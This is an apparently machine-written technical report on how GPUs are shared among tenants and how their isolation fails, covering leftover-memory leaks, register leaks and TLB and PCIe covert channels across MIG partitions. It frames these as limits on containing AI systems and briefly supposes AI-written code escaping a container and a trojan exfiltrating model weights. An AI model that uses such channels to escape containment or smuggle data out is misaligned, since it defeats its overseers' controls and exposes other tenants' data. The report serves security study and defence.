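# GPU Memory Isolation Weaknesses and the Containment of AI Systems

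## How a GPU is shared and what is meant to keep its users apart

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a processor that runs the same instructions on many pieces of data at once. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images, but the same hardware suits the matrix arithmetic inside neural networks, and most AI models now train and run on GPUs. The chips are expensive, and one job often leaves much of a GPU idle, as Kim, Yeom and Kim (2025) note in *Flex-MIG* about the small and medium-sized models that companies commonly run in production. So the owners of GPU clusters put several programs, containers or customers on the same chip.

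A tenant is a user or customer who shares a machine or a GPU with others. GPU hardware, driver software and operating-system features are together meant to keep tenants apart. Any such mechanism is a containment boundary, meant to stop code from reaching data or systems outside its own space. Martín, Flich and Hernández (2026) observe in *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* that the leading products for running several processes on one GPU come from NVIDIA. Much of the public research also concerns NVIDIA's hardware.

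### How a program runs on a GPU

A GPU works alongside a host, which consists of an ordinary processor (the CPU) and that processor's own memory. Every program starts on the host. *Behind Bars*, by Gu, Levine and colleagues, describes the usual sequence: the host program reserves some GPU memory, copies its data there, launches one or more GPU programs, copies the results back and releases the memory. GPU programs are the code that runs on the GPU itself. Programmers call them "kernels", but they are different from the operating-system kernel, the privileged core of a system such as Linux.

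The host program launches work on the GPU by calling CUDA, NVIDIA's programming interface. CUDA forwards the request to the GPU driver, which sets up the work. The driver is privileged host software, and part of it runs inside the operating-system kernel, where a mistake can affect the whole machine.

On the GPU, the program runs as many threads, often millions, grouped into blocks of equal size. Each block runs on a single streaming multiprocessor (SM), the GPU's basic compute unit, and normally stays there until it finishes. An H100, a data-centre GPU that NVIDIA released in 2022, has 132 SMs.

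A GPU's memory is arranged in layers that get larger, slower and more widely shared with distance from the threads. Registers are the closest layer and hold each thread's own variables. Local memory is a small, fast on-chip store through which the threads of one block exchange data. NVIDIA's *Programming Model* calls it "shared memory". The same hardware in each SM supplies both local memory and a first-level (L1) cache. The next layers are a larger second-level (L2) cache and then global memory, the GPU's main memory, which holds a model's weights and working data. On the H100 that Gu and colleagues tested, the L2 cache holds 50 megabytes and global memory 80 gigabytes. Registers and local memory belong to one SM, while the L2 cache and global memory serve every SM on the chip, and therefore every tenant unless something divides them.

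Page tables are the main thing that stops one program from reading another's part of global memory. A GPU program uses virtual addresses, which the GPU's memory management unit translates into physical addresses by looking them up in a page table. Lookups take time, so each SM keeps recent results in a small cache, the translation lookaside buffer (TLB). When the TLB has no entry for an address, the request goes on to the memory management unit (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026, *PAGE404*). The resources a program holds on the GPU make up its context, which NVIDIA's *Concepts* likens to a process on a CPU. Each context has its own address space. If a physical page is not in a program's table, the program has no address with which to request it.

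This protection depends on the page table being correct, and therefore on the driver and hardware that maintain it. A page table only limits which addresses a program can reach. It does not erase data that an earlier program left in a page or hide how long an access takes. The GPU assigns registers and local memory separately from the page table, when it places a thread block on an SM.

### The host's side: direct memory access, containers and virtual machines

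A GPU also reads and writes the host's memory. Its copy engines do this by direct memory access (DMA), which moves data without the CPU handling each piece. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *VFIO* page, letting a device read and write system memory poses "the greatest risk to the overall system integrity". A GPU with unrestricted DMA could overwrite the operating-system kernel, and the GPU's page tables could not prevent it.

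The safeguard is the IOMMU, host hardware that limits which parts of the host's memory a device may read or write. Its translation tables are separate from the GPU's. Some devices, however, can exchange data with each other without going through the IOMMU, so Linux groups them together and allows each group only one owner. A device may also cache translations. Under Address Translation Service, as Nazaraliyev and colleagues explain, the device obtains a translation once and then sends physical addresses directly to host memory, so the host relies on the device to use only the addresses it received. Because an IOMMU mostly works at the level of whole devices, it ordinarily does not separate two programs on the same GPU.

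Most tenants reach a GPU from inside a container, which is a group of processes to which the operating system gives its own view of files, network and other processes. All the containers on a Linux host run on what NVIDIA describes as "a single Linux kernel", the core of the operating system, even though each container looks like a separate machine from the inside. NVIDIA supplies tools, described in its *Architecture Overview*, that configure a container so that the programs inside it can use the host's GPU. Those programs send their requests to the same driver as everyone else on the machine. Nazaraliyev and colleagues stress that this holds even when every container has its own hardware partition of the GPU. A program in any container that can use the GPU might therefore be able to exploit a flaw in the driver.

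A virtual machine provides stronger isolation than a container. It imitates a whole computer and runs its own operating-system kernel, while a hypervisor on the host keeps the virtual machines apart with help from the processor. Dark Reading's *Containers in the Cloud Are Great, but Are They Secure?* draws the same contrast with containers. An attacker who takes over the operating system inside a virtual machine must still get past the hypervisor, whereas the boundary around a container is the host's kernel itself. Some designs fall in between, such as Google's gVisor, which puts an extra software layer between a container and the host's kernel.

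### Sharing by software: time-slicing and Multi-Process Service

The simplest way to share a GPU, and the default, is for a hardware scheduler inside it to give each context with waiting work a turn. Under this scheme, according to NVIDIA's *Architecture*, compute work from two contexts never runs at the same moment. The scheduler divides only time, so the contexts use the same SMs in turn and share the L2 cache, global memory and its bandwidth.

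Cluster operators usually set this up through Kubernetes, software that groups containers into pods and assigns the pods to machines. NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes* describes how an administrator can advertise one GPU as several "replicas" and give each to a different pod. The GPU gives equal time to every process, and nothing limits how many processes a pod can run, so a tenant that starts more of them gets more GPU time.

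Vendors disagree about how well time-slicing separates tenants. NVIDIA writes that there is "no memory or fault-isolation between replicas", and AWS's *Use time-slicing with NVIDIA GPUs on Amazon EKS* also rules out memory and compute isolation. But Google Cloud's *About GPU sharing strategies in GKE* says that time-slicing isolates address spaces, performance and errors at the software level, though nothing enforces memory limits. The vendors most likely mean different things by memory isolation. Each context keeps its own address space, so an ordinary read should not reach another tenant's memory, but no tenant has memory reserved for it, and one can take so much that the others run out. The disagreement about errors is harder to explain, because NVIDIA's own description of a context includes fault isolation. An operator would be wise to assume that time-slicing provides neither memory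 nor fault isolation.

Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets several processes use the GPU at the same time instead of in turns. A server process on the host coordinates the resources its clients share, but on GPUs since the Volta generation, clients submit their work directly to the hardware. Each client has its own GPU address space, and an administrator can cap its share of threads and its memory use. The thread cap does not reserve hardware for a client, and NVIDIA's *When to Use MPS* warns that GPU programs from different clients may run on the same SM. Clients also share caches, memory bandwidth and scheduling hardware.

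A fatal fault in one MPS client can also force others to exit. In NVIDIA's example, client A runs on GPU 0, client B on GPUs 0 and 1, client C on GPU 1 and client D on GPU 2. A fatal fault in A forces A, B and C to exit, because B shares a GPU with each of the other two, while D keeps running. Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026) see this as a reason why clusters with many tenants have been slow to adopt MPS, and they propose a redesign that isolates memory faults, the most common kind. By default, an MPS server accepts clients from one user account at a time. A multi-user mode removes this limit by making every client appear as the administrator's account, and NVIDIA tells operators to enable it only if isolation between users "can be safely disregarded".

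Whether MPS should rank above time-slicing is debatable. It adds explicit limits, and NVIDIA's comparison of the methods lists it as providing memory protection. But it runs tenants at the same time on the same hardware, a fault in one can spread to the others, and Google Cloud considers it best for cooperating processes that act as a single application. A newer NVIDIA option, Green Contexts, reserves SMs for a particular process, but Martín and colleagues note that it does not divide memory.

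### Sharing by hardware: Multi-Instance GPU

Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), which NVIDIA introduced with the A100 in 2020, physically divides the chip into up to seven instances. Each has its own SMs and, according to NVIDIA, its own path through the memory system, with separate ports on the crossbar that connects the SMs to memory and separate L2 cache banks, memory controllers and address lines to the memory chips. MIG divides a 40-gigabyte A100 into eight 5-gigabyte memory slices and seven compute slices, and the smallest instance has one of each. The driver sets up the division and the hardware enforces it. AMD's MI300X has a similar feature called Core Partitioned X-celerator.

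However, instances come only in fixed sizes, so on that A100 a job that needs five compute slices and 25 gigabytes has to take the largest instance, with all seven slices and 40 gigabytes. The GPU must also be idle before its layout can be changed, and Kim and colleagues found that the change itself took 100 to 120 seconds. These limits help to explain why operators still use the software methods.

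Tenants still share some components under MIG. Those in containers depend on the same host driver, and Gu and colleagues point out that MIG does not guarantee protection for the PCIe bus, which links the GPU to the host. An administrator can also time-slice an instance or split it into "compute instances" that have their own SMs but use the same memory. How well MIG isolates two tenants therefore also depends on whether they have separate instances.

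The word "isolation" often refers to performance. NVIDIA says the separate memory paths give predictable throughput and latency, whatever the neighbours are doing. Martín and colleagues tested this kind of isolation on an A100. One process ran a neural network at its highest sustainable rate while a second process steadily increased its own load, and they counted the first one's missed deadlines. They concluded that MIG isolates processes well. Their experiment shows that a neighbour has little power to slow a tenant down, but it did not test whether the neighbour can learn anything about the tenant. NVIDIA also makes claims about secrecy. According to Gu and colleagues, it presents the second generation of MIG, which arrived with the H100, as a foundation for confidential computing (hardware protection meant to keep data secret even from the machine's operator) and as a defence against attacks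 through the cache.

### Sharing through virtual machines: vGPU and passthrough

NVIDIA's vGPU software divides one physical GPU among several virtual machines. The Virtual GPU Manager runs on the hypervisor and creates the virtual GPUs. Each virtual machine loads its own driver, whereas containers share one. Each virtual GPU receives a fixed portion of global memory and, according to NVIDIA's *Overview*, keeps it until an administrator destroys that virtual GPU.

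Virtual GPUs get compute in one of two ways. In the time-sliced mode they take turns on the SMs, and in the MIG-backed mode each has a MIG instance with its own cache and memory bandwidth. Two Blackwell server models also allow turn-taking inside an instance. NVIDIA claims "strong hardware memory and fault isolation" for both modes. This is a far bolder claim than it makes for time-slicing in Kubernetes, even though tenants take turns on the same SMs there and in time-sliced vGPU. The visible differences are that vGPU reserves memory for each tenant and gives each a separate driver. Tenants still share the manager on the host and, in the time-sliced mode, the SMs. The driver in the virtual machine has what NVIDIA calls "direct access to the GPU", so separation during ordinary work depends on the GPU's address translation as much as on the manager. Nazaraliyev and colleagues add that vGPU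 does not support Arm platforms. On NVIDIA's Arm-based Grace Hopper machines, they therefore treat a MIG instance inside a container as the strongest separation between tenants who share a GPU.

Passthrough gives a whole GPU to one virtual machine, so nobody else uses its caches or global memory at the same time. On Linux, the host detaches the GPU from its own driver and hands it over through the VFIO framework. The driver inside the virtual machine then controls the GPU directly, and the IOMMU confines the GPU's memory accesses to the memory the host has allotted. Other customers may still share the rest of the host, and in a cloud the same card probably served another customer recently. Passthrough also protects the virtual machine only as a whole. NVIDIA supports time-slicing inside a virtual machine that has a passthrough GPU, and containers that share the card this way are no better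 separated from one another than they would be on bare hardware.

### What can fail, for whom, and how anyone knows

When one of these boundaries fails, the attacker may be able to read or change another tenant's data, or gain the host's privileges. A crash that spreads between tenants, as under MPS, disrupts their work but does not reveal or change any data.

One tenant can read another's data directly by copying bytes, such as part of a model's weights or a user's prompt. It can also infer information from an unintended signal, usually timing, which is called a side channel. If two tenants share a cache, one can time its own memory accesses and detect when the other's activity slows them, even though the page tables are working as designed. A covert channel uses the same kind of signal to pass data between two cooperating programs across a boundary that should block it. One program deliberately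 causes delays and the other measures them. Covert channels are easier to build than side channels because the sender can choose the clearest signal available, so a fast covert channel is only weak evidence that an unwitting victim would leak anything of value.

An attacker who can change another tenant's data might corrupt a model's weights without learning their values. Page tables should block ordinary writes to another tenant's memory. Physical effects can also change bits in memory chips, and many data-centre GPUs use error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits to detect or repair such changes. Gaining the host's privileges is the most serious outcome, because the host's operating-system kernel and driver maintain the page tables and containers that separate tenants. Lesser failures can lead to this outcome, for example when a stray write changes a page table.

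The attacker's starting point also matters. A process under the same user account as its victim already has broad access to the machine, so a successful attack from there reveals little about cloud security. Another tenant has a separate account, container or virtual machine, and must first get onto the same GPU. Nazaraliyev and colleagues assume such an attacker, without administrator rights and in a different MIG instance, and cite earlier demonstrations that cloud customers can arrange to be placed beside a target. A program inside a container may instead be trying to escape to the host, even if it has no neighbour to spy on. It could be anything from a customer's malware to code that an AI agent has just written.

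Vendors' documents establish what a boundary is supposed to do. Laboratory experiments can prove that it fails on a given GPU with a given driver and configuration, and can measure how much information leaks, but attacks can look more effective on a quiet test machine, and a success there does not show that anyone has tried the attack in a cloud. Analysis of driver code can reveal flaws that nobody has exploited and identify the versions that contain them. A working demonstration is better than a severity score at showing whether a flaw can give an attacker control of the machine. Case reports of container escapes trace a complete path from container to host, usually in software that the vendor has since repaired, so they are strong evidence about one version and weaker evidence about later ones. Only observation of systems in use can show how many machines are exposed or whether attacks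 have happened. Even then, an absence of reports proves little, because a tenant who only times its own memory accesses leaves almost nothing for an operator to find.

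## Experiments on data left behind in GPU memory

When a program releases memory, its data stay there until something overwrites them. The next program to receive that memory can read the old data before overwriting them. Page tables do not prevent this, because the memory now belongs to the new program. Operating systems solved this problem for ordinary memory long ago. As *Vulnerable GPU Memory Management* (2016) explains, a system may leave freed memory untouched for a while, but it guarantees that a process will find only zeros in memory it has not yet written to. GPUs managed their own memory and did not provide this guarantee.

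Clearing memory takes time that the GPU could use for computing, because it has to write over the old data. In *CUDA Leaks*, Di Pietro, Lombardi and Villani (2013) suspected that vendors had skipped this step to save time. They measured the delay on two NVIDIA cards, a Tesla C2050 for high-performance computing and a consumer GeForce GT 640. For global memory, the delay grew in proportion to the amount cleared, and it grew faster on the GeForce, which had only 2 SMs to do the clearing, compared with the Tesla's 14. Clearing local memory added a fixed 0.27 milliseconds on the Tesla and 1.66 on the GeForce. The researchers considered this delay too small to matter, which is true for a program that runs once. But a language model launches at least one GPU program per layer for every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces, so the delay would recur thousands of times in a single reply.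 Newer chips should clear memory much faster, but they still have to do it just as often.

### Uncleared global memory in the 2010s

Di Pietro and colleagues ran an honest process and a spying process on each card. The spy used standard CUDA features and had no administrator rights. After the honest process ended, the spy could receive that process's global memory and, in the best case, recover everything in it. Local memory also leaked completely, but only while the honest process was alive, because CUDA cleared local memory when a process exited.

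They also found a more serious flaw on the GeForce. When a program has more variables than its registers can hold, the excess goes into global memory, and some of the space the GeForce allocated to the spy for this still belonged to the victim. The spy could therefore read data the victim was still using. It could not change that data. Across 1,000 runs in which the spy tried to interfere, every result the victim computed was correct.

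To test how serious such leaks could be, Di Pietro and colleagues attacked a public GPU implementation of AES, a standard encryption method, through the uncleared global memory. The spy recovered the original text or part of the key in about 30% of attempts on the GeForce and 12% on the Tesla. A real attack would have been harder, because the spy identified its successes by searching for a text and a key that the researchers already knew. The spy could also read only what the encryption program left in memory when it ended. This program stored the original text separately from the ciphertext, so the text was still there, but another program might have left only harmless ciphertext.

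Lee, Kim and colleagues (2014) found in *Stealing Webpages Rendered on Your Browser by Exploiting GPU Vulnerabilities* that widely used GPUs from both NVIDIA and AMD allocated new memory pages without clearing them. According to *A Survey of Techniques for Improving Security of GPUs* (2018), one group of researchers found that resetting the GPU left old data in place and that only a hard reboot removed it.

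Evidence of how drivers changed afterwards is patchy. By 2023 NVIDIA's GPUs no longer seemed to leak local memory, and Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024), in *LeftoverLocals*, suspect that this was because earlier research had concentrated on NVIDIA. In February 2025, eleven years after Lee and colleagues' paper, AMD disclosed that its Linux drivers could still let one process read what another had left in global memory (CVE-2024-36353, severity 6.5 out of 10). According to AMD's *Cross-Process GPU Memory Disclosure*, the flaw was fixed in version 6.10 of the Linux kernel, and fixed drivers for its Radeon cards followed in May 2025. AMD lists its Instinct data-centre accelerators, from the MI100 to the MI300X, as not affected, and it does not believe that the flaw reaches products using ROCm, its software for general computing on GPUs. If AMD is right, most AI work on its data-centre hardware was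 not exposed to this leak.

### LeftoverLocals

Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf, then at the security company Trail of Bits, studied local memory instead. GPU programs use it heavily when they multiply matrices, which is most of what a neural network does, so it often contains pieces of a model's weights and of the data passing through the model. Sorensen and Khlaaf tested whether one process could read what another had left there. A "writer" process filled local memory with a known value, and a "listener" process checked for that value in local memory it had not written to.

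| Vendor | Devices tested | What the listener found |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | iPhone 12 Pro, iPad Air (3rd generation), MacBook Air (M2) | The marker value on all three |
| AMD | Radeon RX 7900 XT, Radeon RX 6700 XT, Ryzen 7 5700G | The marker value on all three |
| Qualcomm | Two phones, with Snapdragon 8 Gen 2 and Snapdragon 835 chips | The marker value on both |
| Arm | Galaxy Tab A, Google Pixel 6, Google Pixel 7 | Values other than zero, but never the marker |
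| NVIDIA | GeForce RTX 4070 | Only zeros |
| Intel | NUC mini-computer | Only zeros |
| Imagination | One Motorola phone | Only zeros |

Eight of these fourteen devices leaked. (Sorensen and Khlaaf give the total as eleven in their text, but their tables list fourteen.) Arm examined its own results and concluded that the stray values did not come from another process. The Imagination device tested did not leak, but Google later observed the leak on other Imagination GPUs, so a clean result on one device is weak evidence about a vendor's other products.

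The researchers then used the leak to eavesdrop on a chatbot. The victim ran WizardLM, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on a Radeon RX 7900 XT, using llama.cpp, an open-source program for running language models. The attacker was a separate process on the same machine. First, it collected enough fragments of weights from local memory to recognise which public model the victim was using, and could then download a complete copy. Next, it captured the input to the model's last layer, which multiplies that input by a large matrix of weights to choose the next token. The matrix is far too big to fit in local memory, but the attacker already had it from the public copy, and the input is small enough to leak whole. The attacker could therefore repeat the multiplication and recover each token of the reply.

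The Radeon has 84 compute units, AMD's counterpart of SMs, each with 64 kilobytes of local memory. That is about 5.5 megabytes in total, all of which Sorensen and Khlaaf say can leak each time a GPU program runs. They put the leak at 181 megabytes per query. The model has about 33 layers, and 33 times 5.5 is 181.5, so their figure seems to count all of local memory once per layer. Around 80 megabytes of it would be weights, which is more than enough to recognise a public model but a small part of the several gigabytes such a model occupies. The attack reconstructed a conversation and did not copy a secret model. What such leaks could reveal about secret weights is a separate problem.

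The reconstruction contained errors, but an eavesdropper could still follow the reply easily. Sorensen and Khlaaf describe the types of error but do not give a rate. The attacker's program sometimes ran twice before the chatbot produced a new token, which printed the same token twice, and sometimes ran too late and missed one. Occasionally it captured other data instead of the last layer's input and printed junk. When it captured a slightly corrupted copy of the input, it could print a wrong but related word, such as "Facebook" in a text that mentioned Google and Amazon.

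Sorensen and Khlaaf demonstrated the attack on a modified version of llama.cpp. At the time, the program did not keep the last layer's whole input in local memory, so they replaced that part with their own version, which did. They argue that their version follows normal practice for fast GPU code and that a more complicated attack would have worked without the change. Both claims are plausible, but the experiment did not show an attacker reading replies from llama.cpp as its users actually ran it.

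The attacker needs only ordinary access to the GPU, but must run its own code there while the victim is using it. The two programs take turns, and the attacking program reads the data that the victim's program left behind on its last turn. On Linux servers with several users, data leaked between user accounts and between Docker containers. The attack was harder on phones, where the researchers could not keep the attacking app running in the background while another app was in front, so they had to run the two side by side or switch quickly between them. A malicious website appears unable to carry out the attack, because WebGPU, the interface through which web pages run GPU programs, clears local memory first. The researchers' WebGPU test found only zeros, even on devices that leaked through other interfaces.

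A victim would be unlikely to notice. The listener hardly slows the machine, and GPUs do not log reads of uninitialised memory.

### Whispering Pixels and leftover registers

Registers can leak data in the same way. In January 2024, the month Trail of Bits announced LeftoverLocals, *Whispering Pixels* (Pustelnik, Sass and Seifert, 2024) reported that GPUs from Apple, NVIDIA and Qualcomm gave new programs registers without clearing them. The tests used a MacBook Air with Apple's M1 chip, an iPhone X, a Samsung Galaxy A52 with a Qualcomm GPU, and a desktop with an NVIDIA GeForce RTX 2070.

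On the Apple and Qualcomm GPUs, a program could read any value that the previous program had left in a register, including intermediate results. On the NVIDIA card, it could read only values that the previous program had also written to memory. This restriction gives neural networks little protection, because PyTorch and tinygrad, the two AI frameworks the researchers examined, run each layer as a separate GPU program, so every layer has to write its output to memory before the next one can use it.

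Pustelnik and colleagues attacked a small image-recognition network for 28-by-28-pixel pictures and GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The output of the image network's first layer still looks much like the picture. On the Samsung phone, the attacker recovered up to 44.4% of one such output after the victim had run the network only once. GPT-2, which ran on the NVIDIA card, begins by turning each token and its position in the text into a list of 768 numbers. With 50,257 possible tokens and 1,024 possible positions, there are about 51 million such lists. Anyone with a copy of the model can calculate them, so a leaked fragment of a list is enough to identify the token. They report that they reconstructed the text with 100% accuracy, at 22.5 seconds per token on a desktop processor.

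That is a better result than the LeftoverLocals reconstruction, and it recovers the model's input as well as its reply. But GPT-2 is tiny by present standards. The researchers argue that the method would work on much larger models because they all begin with a similar step, but they did not test it on one.

The same leak also works as a covert channel, which carried up to 413 megabits per second on the Apple GPU, 241 on the NVIDIA card and 19 on the Qualcomm GPU. Pustelnik and colleagues treat these speeds as an upper bound on how fast an attacker could extract data from a particular victim.

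This attack requires more skill than LeftoverLocals. Ordinary compilers never produced code that read an uninitialised register, so the researchers had to alter the GPU's machine code by hand. The attacker must also know which model the victim is running. Chrome, Firefox and Safari all cleared registers before running a web page's GPU code.

In the two studies, NVIDIA's RTX 4070 left no data in local memory, while its older RTX 2070 leaked data through registers. This matters to anyone relying on a vendor's assurance, because a GPU can clear one kind of memory but not another. A clean test of local memory therefore does not show that registers or global memory are cleared.

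### Clearing memory as a defence

Clearing works only if no other tenant's program can run between the victim's program and the clearing. Sorensen and Khlaaf found that Mesa, an open-source set of graphics drivers, did not ensure this on AMD GPUs. It cleared local memory with a separate GPU program, and a listener already waiting in the queue could run before that program. To prevent this, the driver or hardware has to treat the computation and the clearing as a single step.

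Programmers can also protect themselves by making each GPU program erase its data before it ends. But a compiler may delete the erasing instructions because nothing later uses their result, and the code that needs changing is often deep inside libraries that the programmer did not write. Pustelnik and colleagues found that this method clears registers on Apple and Qualcomm GPUs but not on NVIDIA's. They think the simplest remedy is firmware that clears registers when it assigns them to a new program. This has to come from the vendor, because GPUs generally run only firmware that the vendor has authenticated.

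So users mostly depend on vendors, whose responses to LeftoverLocals varied widely. Trail of Bits reported the flaw to CERT/CC, an American organisation that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, in September 2023 and published it on 16 January 2024. The flaw's public identifier is CVE-2023-4969.

AMD has published the most detail about its fix. In January 2024, ITPro's *GPU memory vulnerability could allow hackers to access LLM responses* quoted AMD's plan to release a new operating mode by March that would stop processes from running in parallel on the GPU and clear local memory between them. The first drivers with this mode came out in May 2024, and it stays off unless an administrator turns it on. AMD's bulletin on the flaw, *GPU Memory Leaks* (SB-6010), now says the mode clears registers between processes. That sentence does not mention local memory, which is what LeftoverLocals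 exposes. AMD probably means both, but an operator might want to ask.

AMD gives no figures for how much the mode slows performance. It expects the slowdown to depend on how many processes would otherwise have run in parallel, with a smaller loss from the clearing itself. Operators who share GPUs between tenants need the mode most, but would also lose the most performance by enabling it.

The fixes arrived slowly. AMD updated the MI300X to separate virtual machines in May 2024, but did not do the same for the MI210 until June 2025. It released drivers for its recent Radeon cards in May and June 2025. AMD offers the same mode against leftover registers (CVE-2024-21969), although Pustelnik and colleagues had not tested any AMD GPU. AMD's *Uninitialized GPU Register Access*, last revised in February 2026, still describes the mode as off by default and still gives October 2025 as a target date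 for the Windows drivers of some older cards. A fully updated AMD system may therefore remain open to both leaks until someone turns the mode on.

Apple did not respond to the researchers until three days before publication, when it confirmed that its A17 and M3 chips contained fixes. According to Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024), one older iPad no longer leaked data in a test on 10 January, but the M2 MacBook Air still did.

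In 2026, CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-49269* described a demonstration on Apple's M1 in which one sandboxed app recovered a random 128-bit secret from another through registers that the GPU had not cleared. Pustelnik and colleagues had found the same weakness in the M1 three years earlier, and Apple had acknowledged their report. Apple says that only legacy hardware behaves this way and that its current chips have a hardware fix. In June 2026, Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-51825 · Apple · M1 Gpu* (2026) listed no known fixed version for the M1. The flaw's severity score of 8.6 looks inflated because it assumes an attack over a network, while the demonstration needed a malicious app on the victim's own computer.

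Qualcomm's January 2024 firmware update covered only some of its products. SC Media reported that the update fixed devices with the Snapdragon 845 but that the Snapdragon 835, which had leaked in the tests, might still be vulnerable. Qualcomm did not publish a complete list, according to TechRepublic's *Attackers Could Eavesdrop on AI Conversations on GPUs*. Imagination had released a full fix to its customers in December 2023. NVIDIA and Arm said that LeftoverLocals did not affect their devices, and Intel did not reply. NVIDIA, Apple and Qualcomm had reproduced the register leak by January 2024 and told Pustelnik and colleagues that they were working on it.

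### Data-centre accelerators and clouds

The LeftoverLocals and Whispering Pixels tests covered phones, tablets, personal computers and consumer graphics cards, but none of the accelerators that AI companies install in data centres, such as NVIDIA's H100 or AMD's MI300X. Sorensen believed that many data-centre uses might be vulnerable because neural networks rely so much on local memory, but that was an inference from how the software works. Pustelnik and colleagues noted that NVIDIA's published material on the H100's confidential computing features did not seem to mention any protection against register leaks, though this omission does not show that the H100 leaks.

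AMD's own records provide better evidence. The company lists fixes for LeftoverLocals on several Instinct accelerators, which implies that it considered them vulnerable. For the MI210 and MI300X, it lists fixes for leaks between virtual machines as well as within them. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-0427* (2026) describes another flaw, made public in May 2026. Firmware on the MI210, MI300X and MI325X failed to clean up "shared register resources", so an attacker in one virtual machine might access those from another. The attacker needs administrator rights inside their own virtual machine, which a cloud customer normally has. AMD gave the flaw a modest severity score of 4.6. The record does not specify which registers are affected, and they may hold settings rather than a tenant's data.

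Sorensen and Khlaaf thought the large clouds were probably safe from LeftoverLocals, though they had no conclusive evidence. In a 2024 talk, Sorensen gave two reasons: AWS and Azure did not let different customers share a GPU, and NVIDIA's and AMD's virtualisation products physically divided the chip. The first reason is sound, but it does not help a company that rents a whole GPU and shares it among its own users or containers, which is much like the setup in which the leak worked. The second is weaker, because in NVIDIA's time-sliced vGPU mode a virtual machine's local memory and registers are safe only if something clears them between turns. Under MIG, each instance has its own SMs, and the known leaks between instances depend on timing instead of leftover data.

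Neither team tested what happens when a cloud reassigns a GPU from one customer to another. The old finding that a GPU reset left data in place makes this worth checking, although drivers and cloud procedures may have changed a great deal since.

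## Timing experiments across MIG partitions

Researchers who test MIG have mostly looked for timing signals rather than leftover data. They search for parts of the machine that the instances still share, and for ways one tenant's activity there changes what another can measure.

### What NVIDIA says MIG isolates

NVIDIA's user guide for cloud providers says that "MIG ensures one client cannot impact the work or scheduling of other clients". NVIDIA's stated reason is that each instance's processors have "separate and isolated paths through the entire memory system". An older NVIDIA article on the A100 describes the instances as "isolated and secured at the hardware level". On its current product page, NVIDIA promises "guaranteed QoS and fault isolation", where QoS (quality of service) means predictable performance.

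NVIDIA's more specific list of what MIG divides includes the crossbar ports, L2 cache banks, memory controllers and address lines, but not the TLBs or the PCIe bus. A reader could reasonably take "the entire memory system" to include at least the TLBs. Three research teams have found leaks through parts not on the list, and Gu and colleagues found one through the L2 cache, which is on the list.

All of these attacks use side channels or covert channels. None reads another instance's memory, and no team reports having tried to. Even a fully successful attack would not give the attacker the victim's weights, prompts or replies unless a program inside the victim's instance was sending them out.

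### The last-level TLB

In *TunneLs for Bootlegging* (2023), Zhang, Allen and colleagues described what they believe was the first attack on MIG. They targeted the TLBs because NVIDIA had explained how MIG divides the cache and memory controllers but had published nothing about how it handles TLBs.

To find out what a TLB contained, the researchers changed a translation in the GPU's page table without clearing the TLB's copy. If the GPU kept using the old translation, the TLB still held it. This method let them map the TLBs much more reliably than timing would have, though an attacker would not have such control over the page tables. They mapped six GPUs from NVIDIA's Turing and Ampere generations, of which only the A30 and A100 support MIG.

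Both have three levels of TLB, and the last level serves every SM on the chip. With MIG on, programs in separate instances could still evict each other's translations from that level, so MIG had not divided it.

A sender in one MIG instance can create a covert channel to a receiver in another by displacing some of the receiver's cached address translations in a pattern that encodes ones and zeros. The receiver reads the pattern by timing its own memory accesses, which take about 50% longer when a translation is missing. On an A30 with two instances, the channel carried 31 kilobits per second with an error rate of 0.2%, or 18 kilobits per second with no errors. In the researchers' scenario, the sender is a trojan hidden in an AI framework, and the trojan has access to a trained model but no permitted way to send it out.

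They repeated the experiment on Puzl Cloud, a commercial service that rented out MIG instances. After opening several accounts, they got three tenants onto one A100. The channel was as fast as in the laboratory, and it did not slow down when the uninvolved third tenant trained an image-recognition network. When the sender's own instance was also training a network, the speed fell to 25 kilobits per second, mainly because the two programs had to take turns. Of the four teams, only this one passed data between separate accounts on a commercial cloud, so its result is the hardest to dismiss as a laboratory effect. At these speeds, sending an encryption key would take a few milliseconds, and sending a 14-gigabyte model would take about six weeks.

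The channel has so little noise because ordinary programs rarely use the last-level TLB. The preceding TLB level can hold translations for 64 gigabytes of memory, and no MIG instance on these GPUs had more than 40. For the same reason, an attacker can learn little from the last-level TLB about an unwitting victim once the victim's program is running.

Zhang and colleagues did find a side channel in the start-up phase, when a program loads its model and data. They could tell from the first 30 seconds which of six AI frameworks, including PyTorch and TensorFlow, a neighbour was using to train an image network. They were right every time, even after changing the network and the dataset. They call the result preliminary. It might help an attacker guess which ready-made container image a neighbour is running, but it does not expose anything about the neighbour's data.

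A full fix requires dividing the TLB in hardware, which does not help GPUs already in use. As a stopgap, the researchers built a monitor that occupies the smallest available instance and floods the shared TLB with noise when it detects unusual activity. The monitor disrupted the channel without slowing the other tenants, but it uses extra power and takes an instance out of service.

They reported the flaw to NVIDIA in October 2022. NVIDIA opened a ticket but had told them nothing more by the time they published. According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA now states in its white paper on confidential computing that Hopper GPUs, the generation that includes the H100, mitigate the TLB side channel. Gu and colleagues do not report testing this, so the claim rests on NVIDIA's statement alone. The flaw remains in the A30 and A100.

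### The PCIe bus

In *Veiled Pathways*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied the "uncore", the parts of a GPU outside its compute cores. They found leaks through the memory clock speed, the video encoding and decoding engines, the JPEG engine, and the PCIe bus. Only the PCIe leak crosses between MIG instances. They demonstrated the others under MPS, where tenants share these parts. MIG gives each instance its own media engines.

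The MPS channels carry only 0.5 to 2 bits per second, but they are easy to use because any user can read each engine's load from NVIDIA's monitoring library, so the attacker does not have to time anything. The team checked the video decoder's load five times a second on a desktop computer and identified which of 40 websites a person was visiting with 89% accuracy.

The PCIe test used an 80-gigabyte A100 divided into seven instances. It timed a copy from the host to one instance while some of the others were also copying data from the host. The copy time grew roughly in proportion to the number of instances copying. Each instance has its own copy engine, but all the data travel over the same bus, so one client can slow another's work, at least when both are moving data.

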